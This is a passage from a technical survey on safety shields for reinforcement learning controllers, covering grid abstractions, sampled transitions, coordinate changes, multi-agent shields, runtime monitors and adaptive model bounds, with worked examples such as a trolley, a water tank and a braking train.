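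The fixpoint algorithm then runs on the cells, and at runtime the shield looks up the cell that contains the current state. The avoid guarantee carries over from the cells to the states because pairing each state with its cell gives a feedback refinement relation in the sense of Reissig and colleagues. This guarantee covers only the moments when the controller acts. To rule out violations between these moments, engineers also have to check the states that the system passes through.

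Suppose a trolley runs on a rail six metres long with open ends. At each step it must roll left or right by between 1 and 1.5 metres. Moving left is safe when the trolley is at least 1.5 metres from the left end of the rail, and moving right is safe when it is less than 4.5 metres from that end, so it always has a safe action. The table shows what the shield allows on three grids, where each cell includes its left end but not its right end.

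| Cell length | Winning region | "left" allowed | "right" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | empty | nowhere | nowhere |
| 3 m | whole rail | from 3 m | below 3 m |
| 1.5 m | whole rail | from 1.5 m | below 4.5 m |

With 3-metre cells, the shield forbids a trolley at 2 metres from moving left, although it would land safely between 0.5 and 1 metre. The same cell also contains positions such as 1 metre, from which moving left could take the trolley off the end. Halving the cells separates these positions, so the shield allows the move from 2 metres. With a single cell, every action can lead to a fall from some position in the cell, so the algorithm finds no winning region.

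### When a finer grid helps

Splitting cells never makes the shield stricter, as long as the set computed for each part lies inside the set computed for the whole cell. Each part of an old winning cell can still use the actions allowed before, because they lead only to parts of winning cells. But smaller cells that cut across the old ones can make the shield stricter. With 2.5-metre cells, the third cell is bad because it extends past the end of the rail. The winning region shrinks to the first five metres, whereas with 3-metre cells it covered the whole rail.

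A finer grid is sure to help if the system has some room to spare. Let V be a set of safe states, each with an action whose successors all lie at least a distance δ inside V. Suppose that moving the starting state by a distance d shifts the possible successors by at most L·d, and that the computed sets R extend at most e beyond the true ones. If the cells have diameter h and

(L + 1)h + e < δ,

then every cell that lies inside V is winning. Different starting points in a cell shift the successors by at most L·h, the computation adds at most e, and a cell touched at its edge extends at most h further. All of this fits within the margin δ. For the trolley, L = 1, e = 0 and δ = 1, so any grid with cells shorter than half a metre works, wherever its lines fall.

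Without such a margin, refinement may never succeed. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2024) describes a system that circles an obstacle, turning 1.2 radians per step. The system never hits the obstacle if it starts outside it, yet on a grid with cells of side 1 the algorithm removes every cell. The paper suggests that finer cells could still work, but no rectangular grid can work for circles that fit inside the modelled square. Rotation preserves area, so it would have to map the winning cells exactly onto themselves. Since 1.2 radians is not a rational fraction of a full turn, the winning cells would then have to form a round shape, which a finite number of rectangles cannot do.

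Engineers can also make the shield allow more actions without refining the grid. If the shield receives the exact state, it can compute the successors of that state instead of those of the whole cell, and allow an action if all of these successors lie in the winning region. This is safe because the lookup table contains at least one allowed action wherever the system lands. With 3-metre cells, the trolley at 2 metres could then move left.

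*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes a similar check for continuous actions that needs no grid. The check computes a zonotope, a symmetric shape defined by a centre and a list of direction vectors, that contains every state the system can reach in the next step under bounded noise. An action is safe if this zonotope lies inside an inductive invariant, which engineers still have to find beforehand.

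### Where the transitions come from

The guarantee depends on how the engineers obtain the transitions.

| Source | Contains every real transition if | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability computation | the equations and noise limits are correct | slow, and adds spurious transitions |
| Expert abstraction | nothing left out affects safety | relies on the expert's judgement |
| Simulation from sample points | the samples happen to reach every successor cell | no proof that they did |

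#### Reachability computation

A sound reachability computation encloses everything the equations allow. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, used such a computation to build a grid model for a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. They compute a shield for each possible obstacle in advance. When the robot sees a new set of obstacles, their method allows only the actions that all the relevant shields allow, then repeatedly removes states with no action left until no such states remain. Removing these states prevents the deadlocks that can arise when separate shields have no action in common.

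The advance computation took minutes. Each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a new shield. The robot had no collisions, as the proof implies. To guarantee this, the shield has to treat everything beyond sensor range as unsafe.

Some specifications allow an exact division of the values instead of a grid. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) replaces numerical comparisons with true-or-false variables and adds a formula that records which combinations are possible. In its example, the environment picks a whole number x and the system picks y. If x is below 10, the next y must exceed 9, and otherwise y must not exceed x. The infinitely many values of x fall into three classes: below 9, exactly 9, and 10 or more. For every x in a class, the system can make the same combinations of comparisons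 true. The resulting finite problem has a solution exactly when the original does. But the environment may pick any x at each step, so the specification has to state any limits on the environment's behaviour.

#### Expert abstraction

Experts make models smaller by leaving out variables that do not affect safety. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives temperature and a drone's destination as examples, and Pranger and Könighofer describe this as the first step in their workflow. When Brorholt and colleagues computed a shield for a cart that balances a pole, they used only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Leaving out the cart's position and speed loses nothing, because the equations for the pole do not contain them.

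If a variable might matter, the model can let it take any value at each step, which only adds transitions. A solver described in *The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)* (2016) does this for all variables except those the error signal directly depends on.

Fixing the variable at one value is riskier. The shield synthesis tool in *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) sets every omitted variable to its initial value. This is correct for a clock that always reads zero when the controller acts, but according to the paper, a careless omission can make the shield unsound. For example, if a loaded trolley could roll 1.8 metres, a model that fixed the load at zero would let it move left from 1.6 metres and fall.

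Designers must also decide how to handle states outside the grid, because some variables, such as a bouncing ball's speed, have no obvious maximum. Uppaal Coshy sends every simulation that leaves the grid to a single extra cell. By default it then reports an error, but users can declare the extra cell safe or unsafe. Declaring it safe makes the shield more permissive, but the shield won't prevent violations outside the grid.

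#### Simulation

For systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps, no algorithm can always decide which cells the system can reach. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, therefore simulated each action from evenly spaced points in each cell and recorded where the simulations ended. They compared this with JuliaReach, a tool that computes sound enclosures. In the test task, a player must keep a ball bouncing and decides every 0.1 seconds whether to hit it, but a hit works only when the ball is at least four metres up.

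| Method | Cell size | Setting | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.02 | 2 points per dimension | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| Simulation | 0.02 | 4 points per dimension | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run found |
| Simulation | 0.01 | 4 points per dimension | 19 min | no unsafe run found |
| JuliaReach | 0.01 | time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | start state losing |
| JuliaReach | 0.01 | time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

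To test the simulated shields, Brorholt and colleagues ran a controller that chose random allowed actions for a million episodes. JuliaReach could not prove that any shield existed with cells of size 0.02, and at size 0.01 its enclosures were too loose with the longer time step. Only the sound method's shield comes with a proof, but this looseness meant that the method took over 100 times as long as simulation with four points at the same cell size.

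### Transitions that sampling misses

A simulation records only transitions that can occur and may miss some of them, so the resulting graph underapproximates the exact grid model. Observed transitions can help prove that a goal is reachable, but an avoid guarantee must cover every possible transition, including unobserved ones. Since each recorded transition applies to a whole cell, the graph can also contain spurious transitions that are impossible from some states in the cell.

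Suppose that one of the trolley's cells begins at 1.475 metres, and that every distance between 1 and 1.5 metres is equally likely. From the left end of the cell, a move to the left ends in a fall with probability 0.025/0.5 = 0.05. In general, n independent simulations all miss an outcome of probability q with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ.

For q = 0.05, the chance of missing a transition is 0.36 after 20 simulations and 0.006 after 100, and it falls below one in a million after 270. For q = 0.001, the same confidence takes about 13,800 simulations. As with confidence intervals, the chances of an error add up over all transitions. For 100,000 transitions, each missed with probability one in a million, the chance of missing at least one can be as high as 0.1.

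The starting point matters as much as the number of repetitions. From 1.5 metres onwards the trolley cannot fall when it moves left, so simulations from there would never reveal the danger. In one task with two state variables, Uppaal Coshy ran 20 simulations from each of 16 points per cell. If an outcome of probability 0.05 were possible from only one of those points, the tool would have a 36% chance of missing it.

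Testing the finished shield leaves similar uncertainty. Brorholt and colleagues found no unsafe run among 10,000 for the ball, but their 99% confidence interval for the probability of an unsafe run extends to 0.00053, or about one run in 1,900.

Nevertheless, the sampled shields performed well. When Brorholt and colleagues drew 100 million random transitions of the ball, three sample points per dimension covered more than 99% of them for cells of size 1 or smaller. The 2023 paper gives a second explanation, that a grid model often tolerates small errors.

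Its results for a voltage converter fit this explanation. With cells of size 0.05 and two points per dimension, the method produced a shield that passed every test. With three or four points, it found additional transitions that made the start state losing. The first shield therefore existed only because the model lacked these transitions. It probably passed the tests because many of the coarse grid's transitions were spurious, so omitting them did no harm.

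Engineers can make sampling sound if they know more about the system. If they know the most dangerous value of the noise, such as a roll of 1.5 metres, they can simulate that value directly. If they also know the constant L from the margin condition, they can enlarge the result of each simulation until it covers the outcomes from all nearby starting points.

Data can also provide a guarantee that holds with high probability, as with learned uncertainty sets. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) constructs a safe set and a shield in this way for an unknown system with a particular linear structure. The method works for finitely many actions and for states that are discrete or have few continuous dimensions. The paper suggests local estimates of L as one way to make the result less conservative.

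### Choosing better coordinates

Fine grids quickly become too large, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. By comparison, the equations of a linear system with n variables need only n² numbers (Bulancea, Nilsson and Ozay, 2018, *Nonuniform abstractions, refinement and controller synthesis with novel BDD encodings*).

Changing the coordinates can make a coarse grid sufficient. For the system that circles an obstacle, Brorholt and colleagues replace the horizontal and vertical position with the angle and the distance from the centre. The distance never changes, so no cell outside the obstacle leads to one that touches it, and the algorithm has nothing to remove. For the bouncing ball, they keep the velocity v but replace the height p with the mechanical energy per unit of mass, 9.81p + v²/2, which stays constant while the ball is in the air.

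| Task | Cells, original | Time, original | Cells, transformed | Time, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 176,400 | 2 min 41 s | 27,300 | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 19 min | 650 | 1.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | 900 | 0.51 s | 400 | 0.24 s |

The comparison is only approximate, because Brorholt and colleagues chose the grid sizes so that plots of the two shields looked similar, and neither shield is always more permissive. They also built the models by simulation, so the shields lack a hard guarantee. Uppaal Coshy showed a similar gain in 2025. Its shield for the ball had 1.43 million cells and took 218 seconds in the original coordinates, but had 1,300 cells and took 5 seconds when the coordinates were energy and velocity.

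The transformation is sound if the engineers omit no successors. They map each new cell back to all the original states it represents, compute those states' successors, and map the results into the new coordinates. If several original states share the same new coordinates, the cell represents all of them, which is safe but adds spurious transitions. For example, using the ball's energy and height instead of its energy and velocity makes every cell losing, because energy and height do not show whether the ball is rising or falling.

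The satellite task also shows that looseness can reduce performance. A satellite circles among obstacles and earns a reward for each target area it reaches. On the original grid, the central obstacle made a large area around it count as losing, although staying on course there was safe. With the shield from this grid, the controller earned 0.79, about 30% less than the 1.12 it earned without a shield. With the tighter shield from the transformed grid, it earned 1.50.

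Engineers do not always know a quantity that stays constant. For the pole, Brorholt and colleagues started with a grid of 20 by 20 cells. Running the full algorithm on this grid removes every cell, so they stopped after three steps, when the remaining cells still showed roughly where the safe actions change. They then fitted a cubic curve to the middle of this region and measured angular velocity relative to the curve. In the new coordinates, a grid of the same size gave a usable shield.

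### Shields for several agents

When several controllers act in the same environment, a model of the whole system has to include every controller's variables. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) instead computes a separate shield for each agent. In the paper's main example, cars drive in a line, and every gap must stay between 0 and 200 metres. Each car's shield receives only its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. The shield's model is an overapproximation because it lets everything else vary freely.

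This model is too loose for any shield to guarantee that car 2 never hits car 3, the car in front. In the model for car 2, car 1 can hit it from behind at any time. Cars that collide come to a halt and can no longer be controlled, so after such a hit car 2 cannot be sure to avoid car 3.

Assume-guarantee reasoning solves this by computing the shields in order. No car drives behind car 1, so its shield needs no assumptions to guarantee that car 1 will not hit car 2. The engineers then remove rear collisions from car 2's model and compute its shield, which provides the guarantee that car 3 needs, and so on. Under the theorem behind the method, each shield can rely only on guarantees from earlier ones, because circular assumptions are generally unsound. Each shield restricts only its own car's acceleration, so the shields cannot block each other's actions.

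Unlike ordinary spurious transitions, the removed ones are physically possible, and only the other shields prevent them. If someone switches off car 1's shield, car 2's model no longer contains every real transition, so car 2 loses its guarantee too.

The local models must also label a local state as safe only if every full state that matches it is safe. Suppose two robots must not be in a crossing at the same time. If each shield labels "in the crossing" as safe because the other robot might be outside, both robots can enter.

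Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a joint shield for three cars, two of which had controllers, but stopped after 12 hours, when the computation was less than 3% complete. With the maximum gap reduced to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full range of gaps, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and the same shield worked for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten. However, a joint shield can permit more, because it can coordinate the cars' actions. Engineers also have to choose the local guarantees by hand, and the paper leaves automating this choice to future work.

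### Refining only where synthesis fails

A uniform grid uses small cells everywhere, even where they make no difference. The trolley's exact shield needs only three cells, with boundaries at 1.5 and 4.5 metres, because both actions are safe everywhere between those boundaries. A uniform grid needs four for the same shield.

*Compositional abstraction refinement for control synthesis* (2017) starts with large cells and splits only those that prevent the controller from satisfying the specification. Bulancea and colleagues also start with large cells, and use the result of the fixpoint computation to choose where to add smaller ones. They repeat this until the winning region is large enough or they can prove it cannot grow.

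But a losing cell does not always need splitting, because the real system may be losing there too. The solver in the 2015 synthesis competition distinguishes these cases with a three-valued abstraction, like those built from may and must transitions. It solves the game once with the worst values for the variables it left out and once with the best. It then adds variables where the controller can force the game into the winning set under the best values but not under the worst. Adding a few variables usually reveals many new winning states.

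The same test works for the trolley when one cell covers the whole rail. If an opponent picks the exact position, either action can end in a fall, but if the controller picks it, either can be safe. The cell is therefore undecided, and splitting it in half produces two winning cells. If the trolley rolled between 6 and 7 metres at every step, it would fall from any position, so the cell would be losing under both assumptions and no finer grid could help.

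## When the real system does what the model excludes

Spurious transitions make a shield stricter than it needs to be, but a transition that the real system has and the model lacks can make the shield's guarantees false.

### The effect of one missing transition

In the earlier example, suppose the car is four cells from the cliff edge at speed 3. The road there is icy, so the brakes may fail to slow the car, but the engineers left this out of the model. In the model the state is safe, because braking takes the car to two cells from the edge at speed 2, where it can still stop. The shield allows only braking, because holding speed or accelerating would take the car to one cell from the edge at speed 3. If the brakes fail to slow the car on the ice, it ends up there anyway. No action is then safe, because even perfect braking would move the car forward two cells.

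The car has not yet violated the specification, but it will in the next step. If the model had included the slip, the algorithm would have removed the state in which the car is four cells from the edge at speed 3, and the shield would have slowed the car earlier.

A missing transition does less harm if it leads to a state in the winning region. The avoid guarantee still holds, because its proof relies only on the run staying in the region. The almost-sure guarantee also holds if every state in the region has a path to the goal whose transitions are all certain, because the run can still reach the goal by such a path from its new state.

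The worst-case guarantee of reaching a goal fails more easily. Suppose the dock cart's wheels can spin, so that creeping leaves it where it is. The cart stays in the winning region, but if the wheels spin every time, it never arrives. Each spin delays the cart by one step, so after five spins it may arrive five steps later than guaranteed. If a transition missing from the model leads out of the winning region, all three guarantees can fail.

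How much the avoid guarantee loses depends on how often such transitions occur. Suppose that in each step the real system departs from the model with probability at most η, whatever has happened before. Until the first departure the proof applies, so the probability of a violation within h steps is at most

1 − (1 − η)ʰ.

For η = 0.0001 and 500 steps, this is about 0.049. A shield that limits the total risk to p can exceed that limit by at most the same amount. But engineers rarely know η, since a transition is often missing because nobody thought of it.

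### What the shield does after a departure

A shield stored as a lookup table keeps no record of the departure. If the new state is in the winning region, the shield continues as before, and the avoid guarantee holds again as long as the system does not depart from the model again. If the new state is outside the region, the table lists no allowed action.

By contrast, the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues allows every action once the environment leaves the abstraction, because their construction counts this as a win for the controller. One of the 602 states in the water tank game is a "paradise state", which stands for all pairs in which the environment has left the abstraction. The shield allows every action that leads to a winning state, and every action from the paradise state leads back to it, so the shield never blocks anything again.

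Without this rule, the environment could win on its first move by reporting that a half-full tank has suddenly run dry. The winning region would then be empty, so there would be no shield. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that the controller has to work correctly only in environments that conform to the abstraction.

In operation, the rule switches the shield off just when something has gone wrong. Suppose the controller opens the valve when the tank holds 93 litres. The shield allows this because the model's inflow is at most 2 litres per second. But the pressure in the pipe has risen, and 3 litres flow in during the first second. The shield now reads a level of 96 litres, which is impossible in the model, so the game enters the paradise state. If the controller leaves the valve open, the tank can overflow within the next two seconds, and the shield does not intervene.

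Continuing to enforce the specification would not help here either, because the rule that the valve stays open for three seconds would cause the overflow. An unshielded controller can break that rule and close the valve at once. But the shield cannot leave the paradise state, so a single faulty sensor reading can also permanently switch off a shield that is still needed.

Alshiekh and colleagues note that reaching the paradise state in the field shows that the abstraction is incorrect. Engineers can therefore keep the rule for solving the game, but at runtime treat entering that state as an alarm and hand control to a fallback.

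### Fallback actions and least risky actions

For states outside the winning region, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests either a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or a rule that allows only the safest possible action. Heck and colleagues define the second option precisely. Let V(s) be the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve from s. The safest actions in s are those for which

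Σₜ P(t | s, a) · V(t) = V(s),

so taking one of them does not increase the lowest achievable risk.

A predefined action needs no model at runtime, but designers have to choose it for situations they did not foresee. Braking is usually sensible for a car, but not on a railway crossing. The least risky action takes the current state into account, but computing it requires the model that has just turned out to be wrong.

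The least risky rule also can't distinguish between actions where the danger is greatest. When the car is one cell from the cliff at speed 3, V(s) is 1 in the model, so all actions tie as the safest, including acceleration. If the model is a graph without probabilities, all actions tie in every state outside the avoid region, because the worst-case risk there is always 1. The shield could break ties by choosing the action that can delay a violation the longest, since the real system may behave better than the worst case.

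The shields of Feng and colleagues also have a fallback policy, such as full braking for the train. This policy replaces unsafe actions while the system is inside the invariant, but the proof that a safe action always exists does not cover states outside it.

### Noticing a departure

If the controller observes the state, the simplest check is whether the new state lies in Post′(s, a) after each step. Wrong probabilities are harder to notice because the model still allows each outcome. Engineers need statistics over many steps to detect them.

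Knowing which assumption failed is also useful. Georgescu and colleagues point out that when a model's assumptions are only implicit, it is hard to tell why a shield prevents a task from being completed. They write the assumptions as logical formulas and check them at runtime. When an observation contradicts a formula, they revise the formula using inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples.

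Under partial observation, an empty belief support shows that the system has departed from its model, because none of the tracked states could have produced the latest observation. For example, the robot on the four-cell platform has an edge detector that responds on cells 1 and 4, and its model assumes that every move succeeds and the detector never fails. If the support is {3} and the robot moves right, the model puts it on cell 4, where the detector should respond. If the wheels slip and the detector stays silent, the support becomes empty, which exposes the error while the robot is still safely on cell 3.

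However, a non-empty set does not prove that the model is right. When the detector misses an edge, as in the earlier example, the robot can drive off the platform before any tracked set becomes empty.

### Monitors with a proof

For systems with continuous motion, *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives monitors from a model already proved safe. It uses a theorem prover to turn the question of whether the model could have produced a given change into an arithmetic formula. Evaluating the formula at runtime takes time proportional to its length.

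Their example is a tank whose level x must stay between 0 and m. The controller chooses a net flow f at least once every ε seconds. If x is the previous level, x⁺ the new one and t the time between them, the monitor checks that

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f·t, 0 ≤ t ≤ ε, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0.

The first condition is about the controller's choice, and the others are about the physical system and the timing. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the run starts in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive measurements passes the monitor, the current state is safe. Each pair matches a possible transition of the model, so the measurements together form a run of the model, and all runs of the model are safe.

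Simpler monitors would react too late. If a monitor checks only whether the level is between 0 and m, the tank has already overflowed when the check fails. A monitor that checks the invariant used in the safety proof has a similar problem, because the proof no longer applies once the invariant is false.

Simplex architectures also switch to a safer controller when a check fails. Unlike Simplex, ModelPlex monitors come with a proof of correctness and check the whole model, not just the control decisions, according to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019). *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors do not fully reveal their state.

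With real sensors, the equation x⁺ = x + f·t would almost never hold exactly, so the monitor would keep triggering the fallback. The model therefore has to allow for measurement errors and disturbances. A looser model causes fewer false alarms but makes the shield stricter.

### When detection comes too late

On the ice, a monitor detects the departure from the model when the car is at speed 3 instead of speed 2. By then the car is one cell from the edge and has no safe action left. Mitsch and Platzer likewise warn that a deviation detected by their model monitor "may already have made the system unsafe".

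A prediction monitor supplements the model monitor by checking before each action whether a deviation of bounded size from the model could make the next state unsafe. Suppose the tank holds at most 100 litres, the level is 98.5, and the controller decides every two seconds. The model allows a flow of up to 0.75 litres per second. If the controller chooses 0.7 but the real flow is 1.0, the level reaches 100.5 instead of 99.9, and the model monitor detects the difference only after the overflow. A prediction monitor that allows for an extra 0.3 litres per second rejects any flow above 0.45 and switches to a fail-safe action in time.

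The bound on the deviation is an assumption about the real system, and Mitsch and Platzer state that no safety guarantee is possible without such a bound. But the bound only has to cover the time until the next decision, which is easier than describing all disturbances over the whole run. The fail-safe action must also work afterwards, and for the car that action would be braking, which fails on the ice.

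A shield on a finite graph can use the same idea. For each state and action, engineers list the exceptional successors they want to tolerate. They compute a smaller region inside W′. Every state in this region has an action whose normal successors stay in the region and whose exceptional successors lie in W′. The shield allows only such actions. After one exceptional transition, the run is still in W′, and the ordinary shield can keep it safe if no second exception occurs. Repeating the construction gives a region that tolerates two exceptions, and so on. This is less strict than adding the exceptional transitions to the model, which would protect against any number of them.

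### Learning the model during training

Besides detecting errors, a shield can update its model as it collects observations. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that starts without a model. While the controller trains, the method records what the controller does and what happens, learns an automaton from these records, and regularly computes a new shield from the automaton.

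The learning algorithm, a variant of RPNI, first arranges all recorded sequences in a tree, then merges states that appear to behave alike. If an action led to harm in one situation, merging lets the shield block it in a similar situation where the controller has never tried it. RPNI merges two states unless the data contradict the merge, so with little data it often treats safe actions as unsafe. Waga and colleagues merge states only if the records contain a long enough sequence that continues from both.

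A standard shield would block every action with no recorded outcome, so the controller could never explore. Waga and colleagues instead send every unknown transition to an additional state that counts as safe. This state plays the same role as the paradise state in the game, but it represents transitions that nobody has observed yet rather than transitions that the engineers consider impossible.

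The avoid guarantee holds once the learned automaton reproduces every behaviour of the real system. Until then, there is no guarantee for actions whose dangers are missing from the automaton, so the shield may be unable to prevent a kind of harm until the controller has caused it. Waga and colleagues argue that the shield becomes safe in the limit if the controller eventually tries all available actions and the episodes are long enough to reach every state. They also assume that the controller's action and the environment's observable action together fully determine the outcome.

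Waga and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, with 30 training runs for each task and method. In a grid world with two robots, the average number of training episodes with undesired behaviour fell from 6,996 without a shield to 5,623 with one. In a car-racing game, where the undesired behaviour was spinning off the road, the number fell by about 77%. Updating the shield added as much as two and a half hours to training time.

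The effect on the final controllers varied. In a taxi task, the share of test episodes without undesired behaviour rose from 57% to 100%, but in the grid world it fell from 80% to 73%. Waga and colleagues suspect that the grid-world shield also blocked useful exploration because it generalised too broadly from bad experiences.

They also compared their method with an earlier one, safe padding, which keeps the controller away from areas where an action may cause harm. Safe padding counts a state as safe only if every action there is safe, so it often found no safe action. The controller then explored as if it had no shield.

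### Starting with loose bounds

Feng and colleagues start with a model broad enough to cover every system they consider possible. Observations then narrow the model by removing dangers that turn out not to exist, which makes the shield more permissive. Learning has the opposite effect in Waga and colleagues' method, where it adds dangers that were missing from the model.

In one example, a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ when the controller commands u, and the constants θ and φ are unknown. The shield uses a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ to calculate the train's minimum deceleration under braking. Suppose full braking corresponds to u = −1 metre per second squared, and the initial bounds are θ ≥ 0.6 and φ ≤ 0.1. The train then decelerates by at least 0.5 metres per second squared, so it needs up to 400 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If measurements raise the lower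 bound on θ to 0.9, the maximum stopping distance falls to 250 metres, and the shield lets the train accelerate for longer.

Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small probability of being wrong. The shield subtracts this probability from a safety budget and stops updating the bounds when the budget runs out. Averaging several measurements gives a tighter bound for the same share of the budget. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the permitted error is one in a million, the margin for noise is about 0.48 with one measurement and 0.10 with the average of 25.

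A learned policy decides when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must not have access to the measured values. Otherwise it could keep the most favourable measurement and discard the rest, which would make the error probability meaningless. For the same reason, the shield never uses a measurement in more than one control cycle.

The guarantee applies from the first step. If the environment is compatible with the model and the initial bounds are correct, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the safety budget. Better bounds can only enlarge the invariant, so states that counted as safe before learning still count as safe afterward.

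The table compares training without a shield, with a shield whose bounds stay fixed, and with an adaptive shield. Neither shield allowed any crashes. The last three columns show the average return after training.

| Task | Training crashes without shield | Return, no shield | Return, fixed bounds | Return, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill track of unknown slope | 110.7 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
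| Train, irregular tracks, low noise | 102.7 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train, regular tracks, high noise | 94.3 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 325.7 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

In the river task, the robot has to find a bridge with a lamp. With fixed bounds, it never learns where the bridge is, so the shield never lets it cross. In the aircraft task, the shield treats the other plane as an adversary until observations indicate that that plane follows the collision-avoidance rules.

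The budget was 0.001 for all of training in the first task and 10⁻⁷ per episode in the others, which adds up to at most 0.001 over 10,000 episodes. Shielding increased training time by at most 15%.

The guarantee still depends on the family of models that the engineers chose at the start. If the train's acceleration does not follow θu + φ, the theorem does not apply. It also does not apply if θ changes during a run, because the shield treats θ as constant and only ever tightens its bounds. If the brakes wear out after the shield has tightened its bounds to match strong brakes, it will keep using the shorter stopping distance. Resetting the bounds to their initial values restores the guarantee only if those values cover the worn brakes and the train can still stop in time.
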